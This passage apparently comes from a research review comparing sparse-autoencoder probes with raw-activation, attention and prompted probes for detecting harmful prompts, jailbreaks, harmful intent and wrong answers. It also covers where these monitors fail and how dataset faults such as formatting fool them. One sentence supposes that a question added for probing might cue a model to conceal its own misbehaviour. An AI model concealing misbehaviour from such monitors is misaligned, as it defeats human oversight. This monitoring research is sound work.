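The max-pooled SAE probes generally beat last-token probes on raw activations, except on sentiment with few labels. Their performance depended only weakly on the number of latents, and with the largest training set, even 10 latents gave competitive results on harassment. About 1,000 latents worked best regardless of the amount of training data, contrary to the overfitting argument, which implies that a smaller selection should be more useful when labels are few.

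These results are better evidence for pooled latents than Anthropic's, because they cover four tasks and the SAE was not specially prepared for any of them. However, the moderation test sets are small. The harassment set has 149 positive and 373 negative passages, so an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of nearly 0.02. The researchers also tried only the last token, the maximum and the mean for raw-activation probes, so a raw-activation probe with a better way of combining tokens might have done as well as the pooled latents.

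### Prompted probing

The model itself can also combine the information from the tokens. Prompted probing, as Tillman and Mossing call it, does this by adding a question after the text and probing the raw activations at the end of the question. They suggest that max-pooled latents approximate its effect by collecting the evidence directly from the tokens where it appears.

Prompted probing did best with few labels, but with plentiful data it was about as good as max-pooled SAE probes. Adding an SAE to prompted probing improved it little, which suggests that the two methods recover much of the same information.

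An alternative to probing is to compare how likely the model is to output "Yes" or "No" as the next word. This needs no training data and worked reasonably well, but all the probes could beat it with enough labels. The probes were much better at detecting wrong answers on SimpleQA. The model's activations apparently contain information about whether an answer is right that is missing from its direct reply.

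The amount of computation that prompted probing needs depends on where the question goes. Suppose we want to check a passage of 1,000 tokens for 10 kinds of harmful content, with a question of 50 tokens for each. If the question comes before the passage, the model must process the passage again for each question, for a total of at least 10 × 1,050 = 10,500 tokens. If the questions come only after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result, for a total of 1,000 + 10 × 50 = 1,500 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end gave almost as large an improvement, and they used this version for their main results.

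Even so, processing 1,500 extra tokens takes far more compute than running an ordinary probe. The researchers recommend SAE probes when a company has enough compute to train an SAE once but not to process every conversation again. They also see a possible safety advantage in probes that add no question, because a question might cue a model to conceal its own misbehaviour. The study did not test this, and the strong results on SimpleQA suggest that it was not a problem there.

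### Summed and binarised latents

The binarisation method in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* sums each latent's values over all the tokens, then converts the sum to one or zero with a threshold of 1. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty takes all the binarised latents as input, with no selection among them.

The experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 near 100, at early, middle and late layers of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The tasks included detecting toxic text, harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The baselines were logistic regression on the last token's raw activation and TF-IDF. TF-IDF doesn't use the language model; it represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts.

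The binarised latents often did better than both baselines. In one experiment on toxic text in several languages, they had an F1 of 0.85–0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.80–0.85 for raw activations and 0.75–0.80 for latents selected by mean difference.

But the paper's more detailed results for toxic text show almost no difference between latents and raw activations. These are the average F1 scores on the original texts for the two larger models:

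| Model and input | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE latents | 0.759 | 0.794 | 0.766 |
| Gemma 2 9B, raw activations | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.765 |
| Instruction-tuned version, SAE latents | 0.754 | 0.784 | 0.751 |
| Instruction-tuned version, raw activations | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.755 |

With the same texts in English translation, the latents score higher in seven of 12 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one, with an average lead of less than 0.001. The paper does not explain why the gap is so much larger in the other experiment. It favors the full set of latents for its peak performance, but reports that a small selection by mean difference had a higher average and varied less. A high peak helps developers only if they can predict which model, layer and language will produce it.

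The method did well at predicting whether the instruction-tuned 9B model would answer a question correctly. Latents from the 2B model were nearly as good for this as latents from the 9B model, so a small model might help to monitor a larger one. Raw activations generally did worse, but the comparison again used only their last token.

Binarising discards information, since latents with sums of 1.1 and 30 both become 1. One possible reason it still helps is that adding gives long texts much larger inputs than short ones. A latent with the value 0.4 on every tenth token has a sum of 1.2 in a text of 30 tokens and 12 in a text of 300, and binarising turns both sums into 1. Length still has some effect, because a weak latent is more likely to pass the threshold in a longer text.

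Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarising made SAE probes worse. They used the same threshold of 1 but applied it to max-pooled latents, whose values do not grow with every additional token. If the explanation above is right, binarising had less to correct and mainly removed information about how strongly each latent was active. They also kept only 128 latents, whereas the original method used all of them. Their test shows that binarising does not always improve SAE probes, but it does not reproduce the method that produced the favourable results.

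A classifier that uses all 131,000 latents lacks the protection against overfitting that comes from having few inputs, so any advantage must come from the latents' directions, the way the method combines tokens, or the binarisation. Applying the same method to another set of directions would help to separate these causes.

### Attention probes

None of these three studies included a raw-activation probe that could learn which tokens to use. Bricken and colleagues mentioned such pooling as a possible improvement for both latents and raw activations, but did not try it.

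An attention probe has two vectors of weights. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and the vector v determines what the probe reads from it. If x_t is the raw activation of token t, the score of a text is

score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = e^(q · x_t) / Σ_s e^(q · x_s)

The weights a_t are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a text has three tokens, with q · x_t equal to 0, 0 and 3, and v · x_t equal to −1, −1 and 2. The third token gets a weight of e³ / (1 + 1 + e³), or about 0.91, and the others get about 0.045 each. The score is 0.91 × 2 − 2 × 0.045 × 1, or about 1.73. A simple average would have given 0, because the first two tokens would have canceled out the informative third one.

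This probe includes some simpler ones as special cases. If q is zero, all tokens get the same weight and the probe uses the mean. If q is a large positive multiple of v, almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest v · x_t, so the score is close to a maximum over tokens. The probe learns the direction v from the labels instead of relying on arbitrary axes, so rotating the activations does no harm. An attention probe can therefore approximate max-pooling along one learned direction, similar to max-pooling each latent of an SAE.

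It is still a small classifier. On Gemma-2-9B, q and v together contain 7,168 numbers, twice the number of weights in a logistic regression. But its score is not a linear function of the activations, because q affects the token weights through the exponential. The fitting problem is also not convex, so training can end in a poor solution.

Long texts can also dilute the weight of an informative token. In the example above, that token had 91% of the weight. Among 1,000 other tokens for which q · x_t is 0, it would have only about 2%. To get half the weight, it would need a q · x_t of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. An attention probe trained only on short texts may not have learned to produce such a large difference. Max-pooling does not dilute evidence in this way.

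### How much of the SAE probes' advantage remains

Kantamneni and colleagues trained max-pooled SAE probes and attention probes on a random sample of their datasets, using 128 latents for the SAE probes. They counted how often SAE probes won under three conditions:

| SAE probes | Baselines | Share of datasets won by SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
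| Last token or max-pooled, chosen by validation | Last token or attention, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

The paper reports a sample of 60 datasets but lists scores for 46. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46, and none of them is possible with 60. (In the listed test scores, max-pooled SAE probes actually beat last-token logistic regression on 11 of the 46.) The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of five datasets, too few to estimate precisely how much an attention baseline matters. However, SAE probes won only a small minority of datasets in every condition.

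The effect of pooling is clearer in the individual scores. The table gives the test AUCs for some of the tasks where the methods differ most, and the averages over all 46 datasets. The SAE has an L0 of 408.

| What the probe predicts | Logistic regression, last token | SAE probe, last token | SAE probe, max-pooled | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
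| A place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| A tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| A medical text is about digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| An answer about everyday physics is right | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| A person is a journalist | 0.961 | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.935 |
| Two sentences have the same meaning | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.867 |
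| Average over 46 datasets | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

On the first four tasks, the SAE probe does worse than last-token logistic regression without max-pooling and clearly better with it. The attention probe outperforms the max-pooled SAE probe on hate speech and Manhattan and about equals it on happy tweets, so most of the SAE's apparent benefit on these tasks came from using more of the text. Someone who tested only these tasks and left out the attention probe would overestimate how much SAEs help.

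Max-pooling makes the SAE probe worse on the last three tasks. The physics and sentence tasks depend on how one part of the text relates to another, which max-pooling discards. These losses nearly cancel the gains elsewhere, so max-pooling raises the SAE probes' average by only 0.005.

Attention probes beat last-token logistic regression on 18 of the 46 datasets, lost to it on 21 and tied on 7. They still have the highest average because their gains were larger than their losses. Since the better probe varies by dataset, it makes sense to train both and compare them on validation data, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

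Kantamneni and colleagues give two possible explanations for Anthropic's results. The harmful-biology prompts may belong to the small group of tasks on which SAE probes do win, which they could not check because they had no access to those prompts. Or the baselines may have been too weak, since Anthropic's raw-activation probes used either the last token or max-pooling. OpenAI's experiment is better evidence that max-pooled raw activations are weak, because the scores that Kantamneni and colleagues list don't include this method. They include only a probe that joins the top 20 principal components of every token, which had an average AUC of 0.874.

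Goodfire's SAE probes for Rakuten beat well-tuned attention probes. The project classified each token separately, so the advantage cannot come from summarizing a whole text better. This result remains the clearest evidence for SAE probes over attention probes.

The comparison on 46 datasets also left out SAE probes with learned token weights. It gave such weights to the raw-activation probes but combined SAE latents across tokens only by taking their mean or maximum. An attention probe could take latents as input just as easily. It could then select a relevant passage while preserving information about which latents were active together. Comparing it with an attention probe on raw activations would show what the latents contribute when both probes can use the whole text equally well.

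## What a set of latents keeps and loses

An SAE probe can score badly because it is limited to k latents, or because the SAE has lost or blurred the information the label depends on. Raising k shows how much this limit lowers the score. A probe that can use every latent has no such limit, so whatever it still misses is due to the SAE. Both kinds of test suggest that SAEs lose information that some labels depend on, although the loss can be tiny until the test data shift.

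### Effects of k, L0 and width

The AUC rose with k on almost every dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. In their plots for an SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 193, most curves rise smoothly, but a few jump at one value of k, as they would if the ranking had only then reached a latent that matches the label.

One latent is sometimes enough, as with "living room" in English. In a sparser SAE of the same width, the best single latent had an AUC of 0.943 for whether an athlete played basketball, but only 0.907 for spam and 0.830 for whether a person was an actor. Logistic regression on raw activations scored 0.999 on spam, so even what sounds like a single concept can need more than one latent.

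A higher L0 may help because a probe can correct for false activations more easily than for missed ones. If a latent is zero on a text where the concept is present, no regression weight can recover the missing signal, but other latents can offset one that is active by mistake. In *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs with a higher L0 missed fewer occurrences of each concept but produced more false positives, which is better for a probe that combines many latents.

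A higher L0 helps only up to a point. When Gao and colleagues tested single latents from GPT-2 small, scores rose with L0 at first but had fallen by an L0 of 512. That is two thirds of the model's 768 activation dimensions, so the latents were hardly sparse any more. The densest Gemma Scope SAE in the 113-dataset study had an L0 of 408, about a ninth of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions.

The two studies also differ on the effect of SAE width. Kantamneni and colleagues found that AUC declined very slightly as width increased, while Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs generally did better. The number of latents each probe could use may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues looked for the single latent that best predicted each label, and a wider SAE offers more candidates, including more specialised ones. A probe with 16 or 128 latents can combine latents from a narrow SAE into a similar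 predictor.

Newer SAE designs have made little visible difference. The slight upward trend that Kantamneni and colleagues found across eight designs was not statistically significant, although noise could hide a small improvement. But on the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, where repeated training runs give nearly identical scores, the Matryoshka SAE had the best latents of the five designs tested. It is the newest of the eight designs and trains nested groups of latents so that each group can rebuild the activation alone.

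### Equal numbers of inputs

Some comparisons give the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe the same small number of inputs, for example one latent and one entry of the raw activation. Others let the raw-activation probe use the whole activation. Latents win when both probes have the same number of inputs, but a linear probe on the whole activation usually beats both of these small probes. Presenting a result from the first kind of comparison as if it came from the second makes SAEs look much better than they are.

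The 61-task comparison by Gao and colleagues is of the first kind. The best single latent beat the best single entry of the activation. On GPT-4, the latents' scores improved throughout the SAE's training, which used no labels.

Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern with decision trees, which test one input at each branch. They used validation data to choose a depth of five, so a tree could contain at most 31 tests and apply at most five to any one prompt. Trees on latents detected harmful biology prompts better than trees on raw activations, but both did worse than logistic regression. In a smaller illustrative tree, the thresholds were all close to zero, so each branch effectively tested whether a latent was active.

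An invented example shows how both results can hold together. Suppose positive and negative texts differ by 4 units along one direction, and that activations vary independently within each class with a standard deviation of 1. The direction has equal components along 100 entries of the activation, so each entry differs between the classes by only 0.4. The formula AUC = Φ(D / (√2 · s)) then gives these scores for the best linear classifier on each input:

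| Input | Difference between the classes, in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One entry of the activation | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 16 entries | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| One latent, 37 degrees away from the concept's direction | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| The whole activation | 4.0 | 0.998 |

The latent is far better than one entry of the activation, and better than 16, because it already combines many entries in roughly the right proportions. The probe on the whole activation can learn the exact proportions if it has enough labels.

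Gao and colleagues also read each latent before the SAE's activation function, when its value is still a weighted sum of the raw activation plus a constant. A linear probe on the whole activation can reproduce any such latent by copying its weights. Without a regularization penalty, the probe will fit the training labels at least as well as the best latent does, and it can do worse on new texts only by overfitting. Results on the 61 tasks show that an SAE's directions match human concepts better than the activation's arbitrary axes do, but they don't show that the SAE has found anything a linear probe would miss.

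Comparing the probes with equal numbers of inputs matters to someone who wants to understand the classifier. Bricken and colleagues suggest using a decision tree on latents when interpretability matters more than performance. A developer who only wants accurate predictions has no reason to restrict the raw-activation probe to a few entries, since using all of them takes almost no extra compute.

### Probes on the reconstruction

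To find out what the SAE itself loses, researchers can train a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ in place of the raw activation x. Let the probe have weights v and a constant c. Substituting the decoder's formula, x̂ = W_dec z + b′, gives

v · x̂ + c = (W_decᵀ v) · z + (v · b′ + c)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the latents z, with each latent weighted by v · d, where d is that latent's decoder direction. A probe on the reconstruction is therefore a linear probe on all the latents, with no limit on k.

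The same weights on the raw activation give

v · x = v · x̂ + v · (x − x̂)

so the two scores differ only by what the probe reads from the reconstruction error. If the best probe on x̂ does worse than the best probe on x, the error must contain something useful for predicting the label.

Any linear probe on the reconstruction can be rewritten as a linear probe on the latents, but the reverse is usually impossible. On Gemma-2-9B, a probe v on the reconstruction has 3,584 weights, while a probe on the latents of the narrowest SAE has about 16,000. Some probes on the latents express functions that no linear probe on raw activations can.

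Suppose the relevant part of the activation is a single number t, and the label is positive when t is far from zero on either side. Three texts have t = −2, 0 and 2, and only the middle one is negative. A linear score rises or falls steadily with t, so it cannot put both outer texts above the middle one. A JumpReLU SAE could have two latents, one equal to t when t exceeds 1 and the other equal to −t when t is below −1. Their sum is 2, 0 and 2 for the three texts, so a linear probe on the latents can separate the classes. A linear probe on the reconstruction still fails, because the decoder subtracts the second latent from the first and so returns exactly t for all three texts.

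In principle, an SAE probe can therefore beat every linear probe on raw activations. But a small neural network trained on them could learn the same function, and Kantamneni and colleagues included one as a baseline.

### Measuring what the SAE loses

Smith and colleagues trained probes on reconstructions to detect harmful intent. The table shows how far these probes' AUC fell below that of a linear probe on the raw activations.

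| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts from the same sources | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The raw-activation probe was almost perfect on the shifted prompts, so a deficit of 0.048 means the reconstruction probe ranked about one pair in twenty wrongly. The limit on k cannot explain this, because this probe could use every latent. A likely explanation for the jump from 0.0018 to 0.048 is that many patterns separate the two classes in the original data, so a probe can lose some and still succeed. Fewer patterns survive the shift, and the SAE may have discarded part of one of those.

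Fine-tuning removed only about a fifth of this deficit, although it closed about half of the gap for probes with few latents. Fine-tuning may have done more to concentrate the concept in fewer latents than to restore lost information. Training SAEs from scratch on chat data, or resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, made no systematic difference. The researchers suspect that their setup was too noisy to reveal small effects.

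Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic examined what the SAE reconstruction loses. They subtracted the reconstruction from the raw activation, trained a logistic regression on this residual, and added its predicted probability to the SAE probe's inputs. This closed the gap where the SAE probe had done worse than the raw-activation probe, as with the last token on Claude 3 Sonnet.

A probe on the residual alone also did about as well as probes on the latents or the raw activations, which is surprising if the SAE had captured the concept. Bricken and colleagues suggest shrinkage as a possible cause but did not test it. The L1 penalty lowers the values of active latents, so a concept with a strength of 3 or 5 might get latent values of 2 or 4. That would leave 1 in the residual when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, which is enough for a probe to detect the concept. The residual's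 own score would then be weak evidence of what the latents lack, and the improvement from adding the residual to the latents is better evidence. TopK and JumpReLU training does not shrink active latents in the same way, so repeating the experiment on such SAEs would help test the shrinkage explanation.

### Why good reconstruction scores can mislead

The usual measure of an SAE's reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance it explains. This share can stay high even when the SAE loses the information a probe needs. Suppose activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,584 directions, and the label shifts the average by 2 along one of them. That direction alone gives an AUC of 0.92, but it accounts for less than 0.06% of the total variance, so an SAE could drop it and barely change the share of variance it explains.

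Massive activations make the measure still less informative. These are a few entries with enormous values on certain tokens, and they can put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that SAEs rebuild this component almost perfectly. If it holds a share w of the variance, then

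unexplained share outside the component ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, where w is about 0.999, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the component unexplained.

This problem probably explains little of the gap between SAE probes and raw-activation probes. On Gemma-2-9B, w is 0.70, so the usual measure understates the remaining error by a factor of about 3, compared with nearly 900 for Qwen. On Llama-3.1-8B, the component's share falls from 97% to 3% when the first token is left out, and the main probing experiments used the last token. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations without the component and added it back afterwards, the error in the remaining variance fell by 34% on Qwen, but by less than 5% on the other models they tested.

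Another way to measure the loss is by how much it worsens the language model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their SAE of 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. On a more common scale, where 0% is the damage from setting the activations to zero and 100% is no damage, the same SAE scores 98.2%. Neither figure shows which labels a probe could still predict, but the first makes it less surprising that some information is missing.

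### Image models and sycophancy

Image models provide a broader test of probes that can use every latent. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) trained linear classifiers to sort photographs into 100 classes, using either a model's raw output or all the latents of an SAE. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly. Each SAE in the table has twice as many latents as the raw output has numbers, and the column headings give the average number of active latents.

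| Image model | Raw output | 10 active | 32 active | 64 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| CLIP | 89.8 | 70.9 | 86.6 | 87.5 |
| BLIP2 | 96.5 | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 |

The raw output did better than all 54 SAEs in the study. As with language models, more active latents helped and width hardly mattered. With 32 or 64 active latents, making the SAE four times as wide changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

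The researchers used the same classifier settings throughout, which may not have suited both kinds of input equally well. In the experiments described earlier, Olson and colleagues found that SAE latents slightly improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs with two of their models. The loss is therefore common but not inevitable, at least when the test images resemble those used to train the SAE.

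*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for detecting concepts in images, including 39 facial attributes and four artefacts in photographs of skin lesions. On DINOv2, logistic regression on the raw output had an average AUC of 0.88 for the facial attributes and 0.91 for the artefacts. Logistic regression on the SAE's latents averaged 0.84 for both. However, *SWORDBENCH* converted each SAE probe back into a single direction in the raw space before scoring it, which removed any benefit from the latents' thresholds.

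A method that kept only 16 latents did better than the full set, scoring 0.85 and 0.87. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noisy latents. In the 113-dataset study, by contrast, more latents nearly always helped. But the 16-latent method also used the encoder's directions instead of the decoder's, so the smaller selection may not be the cause of the improvement.

Evidence on sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to defer to its user's views, is too inconsistent to be given much weight. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto et al., 2026) reports 100% accuracy for a raw-activation probe and 93–100% for SAE probes, but elsewhere gives about 60% for raw activations and 80% for the SAE. It does not reconcile the two sets of figures.

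### Data with known concepts

*SynthSAEBench* builds activations of 768 numbers from 16,384 known directions, about 34 of which are present at a time. Some concepts occur only together with a more general one, just as a golden retriever is always a dog. The mean F1 scores mentioned earlier, 0.974 for supervised probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE, come from this data.

The supervised probes had several advantages. Each was trained on labels for its own concept and used the threshold that maximized F1. The SAE was trained without labels, and the benchmark counted any latent value above zero as a detection. The probes also covered only the 4,096 most common concepts. The SAE had to use 4,096 latents to reconstruct activations containing all 16,384 concepts, so its training rewarded mixing several concepts in one latent.

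The threshold alone can account for a difference of this size. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 samples, and a latent is active on all 100 and weakly active on 30 others. Its F1 is 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 30), or 0.87. If the 30 false alarms are all weaker than the true detections, its AUC is 1.0, and a slightly higher threshold would raise the F1 to 1.0 too.

The figure of 0.88 therefore describes latents used as they are. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that the way SAEs learn is the bottleneck, because every concept in its data is a linear direction. That seems right about the latents, but the difference in F1 probably overstates what a trained SAE probe would lose, since a probe could adjust the threshold and combine several latents.

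The benchmark also shows that an SAE can keep information without separating it cleanly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores, while Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 scores despite poor reconstructions. When the researchers made the true directions overlap more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the concepts less well. A probe on the reconstruction would not detect this failure, because it can combine badly separated latents.

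### Competing explanations of the gap

**Missing or distorted latents.** The most direct evidence for this explanation is that reconstruction probes did worse on shifted prompts, and that results improved when Anthropic's team added the residual. The image results also support it, since those classifiers could use every latent. Poor selection of latents is a less likely cause, at least for harmful intent, because Smith and colleagues got similar results when they chose latents with an L1 penalty instead of by mean difference. But lost information cannot explain everything. On new prompts from the original sources, using the reconstruction lowered their probe's score by only about 0.002, so on some ordinary test sets there may be very little loss to explain.

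If a label depends on 200 concepts, a probe with 16 latents would perform poorly even if the SAE had a perfect latent for every concept. The smooth rise of AUC with k fits this explanation, but it fits distorted latents equally well, because an SAE that splits one concept over many latents would produce the same curve. Smith and colleagues considered whether harmful intent might be a vague idea that depends on the labellers' values, but noted that the linear probe's success on shifted prompts would then be surprising. That success doesn't rule the possibility out, because a linear probe can add up hundreds of small contributions, and their sum may generalise well even if no small subset of them would.

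The two explanations differ in what a better SAE could achieve. If latents are missing, a better SAE should improve probes at every k. If labels depend on many concepts, a better SAE would help a probe that uses all the latents but do little for one that uses 16. In the synthetic data, latents can be imperfect even when each label matches exactly one direction, so the first problem is real even if labels don't depend on many concepts.

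Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might gain only a mild advantage even from a model's true concepts. Smith and colleagues became less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on shifted data. Where the linear probe already scores 0.999, an SAE probe has almost no room to improve on it.

With few labels, this explanation is less convincing. Return to the example in which the classes differ by D = 4 units along one direction, and suppose the activation has d = 3,584 dimensions with equally strong noise in each. A latent that matched the direction exactly would have an AUC of 0.998, provided the selection step found it. A simple raw-activation probe uses the difference between the two class averages as its direction, and so also picks up noise from every other dimension. With n labelled texts, half of them positive, its AUC is roughly

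Φ( D² / √(2(D² + 4d/n)) )

This is 0.60 for 8 texts and 0.98 for 1,024. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make the task easier for a probe on raw activations, and 8 texts may be too few to identify the right latent. Still, perfect latents could in principle help a great deal when labels are scarce. SAE probes showed no such advantage, which suggests that the latents are imperfect or that the labels do not correspond to single latents.

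Kantamneni and colleagues propose studying probes on small models trained on board games, where researchers know what the model needs to represent, to find out whether better SAEs would help. Researchers could then train one probe on the true concepts and another on raw activations, using the same few labels. If the concept probe still did not outperform the raw-activation probe, better SAEs would not help either.

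## Reading the latents to find faults in the data

An SAE probe that classifies no better than a linear probe may still be easier to check. A linear probe's weights are thousands of numbers that mean little individually, while an SAE probe uses a short list of latents, many of which are described in words. Teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT used such lists to find faults in their own datasets, including formatting that gave away the label. Simpler methods can expose most of the same faults, so latents are mainly a convenience when the data already have labels.

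### How to inspect an SAE probe

An inspection has four steps:

1. List the latents with the largest weights in the probe, or those with the largest mean difference between the classes.
2. Read each latent's description.
3. Look at the texts on which the latent is most active, and note which class they belong to.
4. Decide whether the latent belongs to the concept. If it doesn't, look in the dataset for the pattern that made it useful.

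Neuronpedia, a public website, already has descriptions of the latents in many open SAEs. A language model writes each description after reading passages where the latent is active and, usually, some where it is not. Smith and colleagues also scored their descriptions by having a model predict how active a latent would be on new passages.

A researcher who finds an irrelevant latent can drop it or correct the data. Dropping latents did little to improve transfer to shifted texts in the experiments described earlier, but correcting the data helps every classifier trained on that data.

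Kantamneni and colleagues applied this kind of inspection to their whole collection. For each dataset, they took the 128 latents with the largest mean difference, found the one that worked best alone, and had GPT-4o describe it. Some of the results:

| What the probe predicts | Description of the best latent, shortened | AUC of that latent |
|---|---|---|
| A historical figure was male | References to women | 0.892 |
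| A message is spam | Text messaging | 0.907 |
| A news story is fake | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.968 |
| A headline dates from Obama's presidency | Strings of numbers | 0.782 |
| A place is in Italy | Names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 |
| A news story belongs to a given category | Mathematical or programming notation | 0.988–0.991 |

The first latent fits its task, because its absence suggests the person is a man. The next two are harder to judge. A latent for conspiracy theories will catch many fake stories, but it will miss an invented football result and may flag an honest report about a conspiracy theory. Whether it counts as part of the concept depends on the texts the probe will classify.

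The last row is the most suspicious. It covers three tasks, each about a different category of news, and the same latent did almost perfectly on all of them, which a latent for one category could not do. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to text length, which suggests that the positive and negative examples differed in length. Logistic regression on raw activations scored 1.000 on the two of these tasks for which they list results, but that score alone would not reveal such a flaw in the data.

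### Descriptions that mislead

The "Italy" latent shows that the fault can lie in a latent's description rather than in the data. An AUC of 0.989 is hard to explain if the latent responds to researchers' names, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it responds to Italian concepts. The model that writes a description reads only a few passages. If those happened to be lists of authors with Italian surnames, it could easily have concluded that the latent responds to researchers' names. Someone who read only the description would have discarded a good latent.

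Descriptions also vary with the model that writes them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described one latent, which appears twice in the study, as responding to places and attractions, particularly in travel, while GPT-4o described it as responding to events, activities or items in particular settings. Neither description suggests a link to clickbait, but the latent alone identified clickbait headlines with an AUC of 0.967.

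An accurate description of a latent can still omit the inputs on which the latent fails. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested Neuronpedia's descriptions for Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose descriptions concerned content, such as "political leaders". At layer 53, these latents were inactive on 7% of English paraphrases but 30% of Serbian versions. Serbian is written in two alphabets, and the latents were inactive on 26% of sentences in Latin script and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic.

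Choosing latents that already worked in English and Russian exaggerates the gap with Serbian, as Karne acknowledges, but it cannot explain the difference between the two alphabets. Neither failure was apparent from the descriptions. A latent can therefore look right on inspection and still fail on the texts a monitor will process, as the "living room" latent did in French.

### Formatting that marked prompts as harmless

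Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic inspected their detector of harmful biology prompts and found a latent with a large negative weight, which pushed the prediction towards "harmless". It was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or the use of italics, which have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. The latent was active on 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless, so the classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data.

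When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on most of the synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on the human-written one. The synthetic test sets had the same fault as the training data, so relying on it helped the classifier score well. A developer who looked only at test scores would have put the latent back. The researchers also used the latent to find wording that misled both their SAE probe and their raw-activation probe, so both had learned the pattern.

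They argue that latents are particularly well suited to finding such patterns because individual neurons are less specific and word counts miss abstract properties. They also inspected the entries with the largest weights in the raw-activation classifier, which led them to polite thanks at the end of prompts, a pattern that mattered much less. But this is a weak baseline, because the probe's direction is spread over many entries. Looking at the texts that scored highest on the whole probe might have exposed the formatting, but they did not try this.

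### Questions and instructions

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar fault while building their detector of harmful intent. Their harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chatbots, and their harmful ones from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. One of the latents that best separated the two responded to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that only the Alpaca prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They also found smaller differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formatting of the two sources consistent.

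They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data themselves. But they concede that simpler methods could plausibly have found the fault, given more time.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found closely related faults without an SAE. They trained simple probes on raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using several pairs of sources, including Alpaca with HarmBench. They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of the harmful prompts with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. The edited prompts were meant to be harmless, but on Gemma-3-4B the probe trained on Alpaca and HarmBench classified only 24.5% of them that way. The figure rose to 90.5% after GPT-4o also rephrased the edited prompts so that they no longer sounded like the harmful ones, so the probe had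 apparently learned how HarmBench phrases its requests.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the counts of words and short phrases, and its accuracy was above 95% on most pairs of datasets. This check takes seconds and needs no language model. If counting words can separate two datasets, a probe's high score on them is weak evidence that it detects intent. A word count that included punctuation would probably have ranked the question mark near the top.

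The word-count classifier shows that an easy pattern exists, but not that the probe uses it. The rewriting test shows whether the probe uses a pattern, but only if the researcher thought to vary that pattern. Reading the list of latents, however, led Smith and colleagues to a pattern they had not suspected.

### Punctuation at the end of AI-written text

One of the 113 datasets contains texts labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single latent had an AUC of 0.82 on this task, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. (GPT-4o had described the latent as responding to statistical or numerical data, another misleading description.) They traced the result to the last token of each text. The AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human-written ones with a space.

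The fault was large. If the latent were either on or off, an AUC of 0.82 would mean that the share of texts on which it was active differed by 64 percentage points between the classes. The fault was also at the last token, the only one the probes read.

The classes differed in more than the final token. Logistic regression on raw activations scored 0.975. An SAE probe that averaged its latents over all the tokens still scored 0.916, even though one final character has little effect on that average in a long text. Some of that performance could reflect how ChatGPT writes, and some could come from faults in the data that nobody has found yet.

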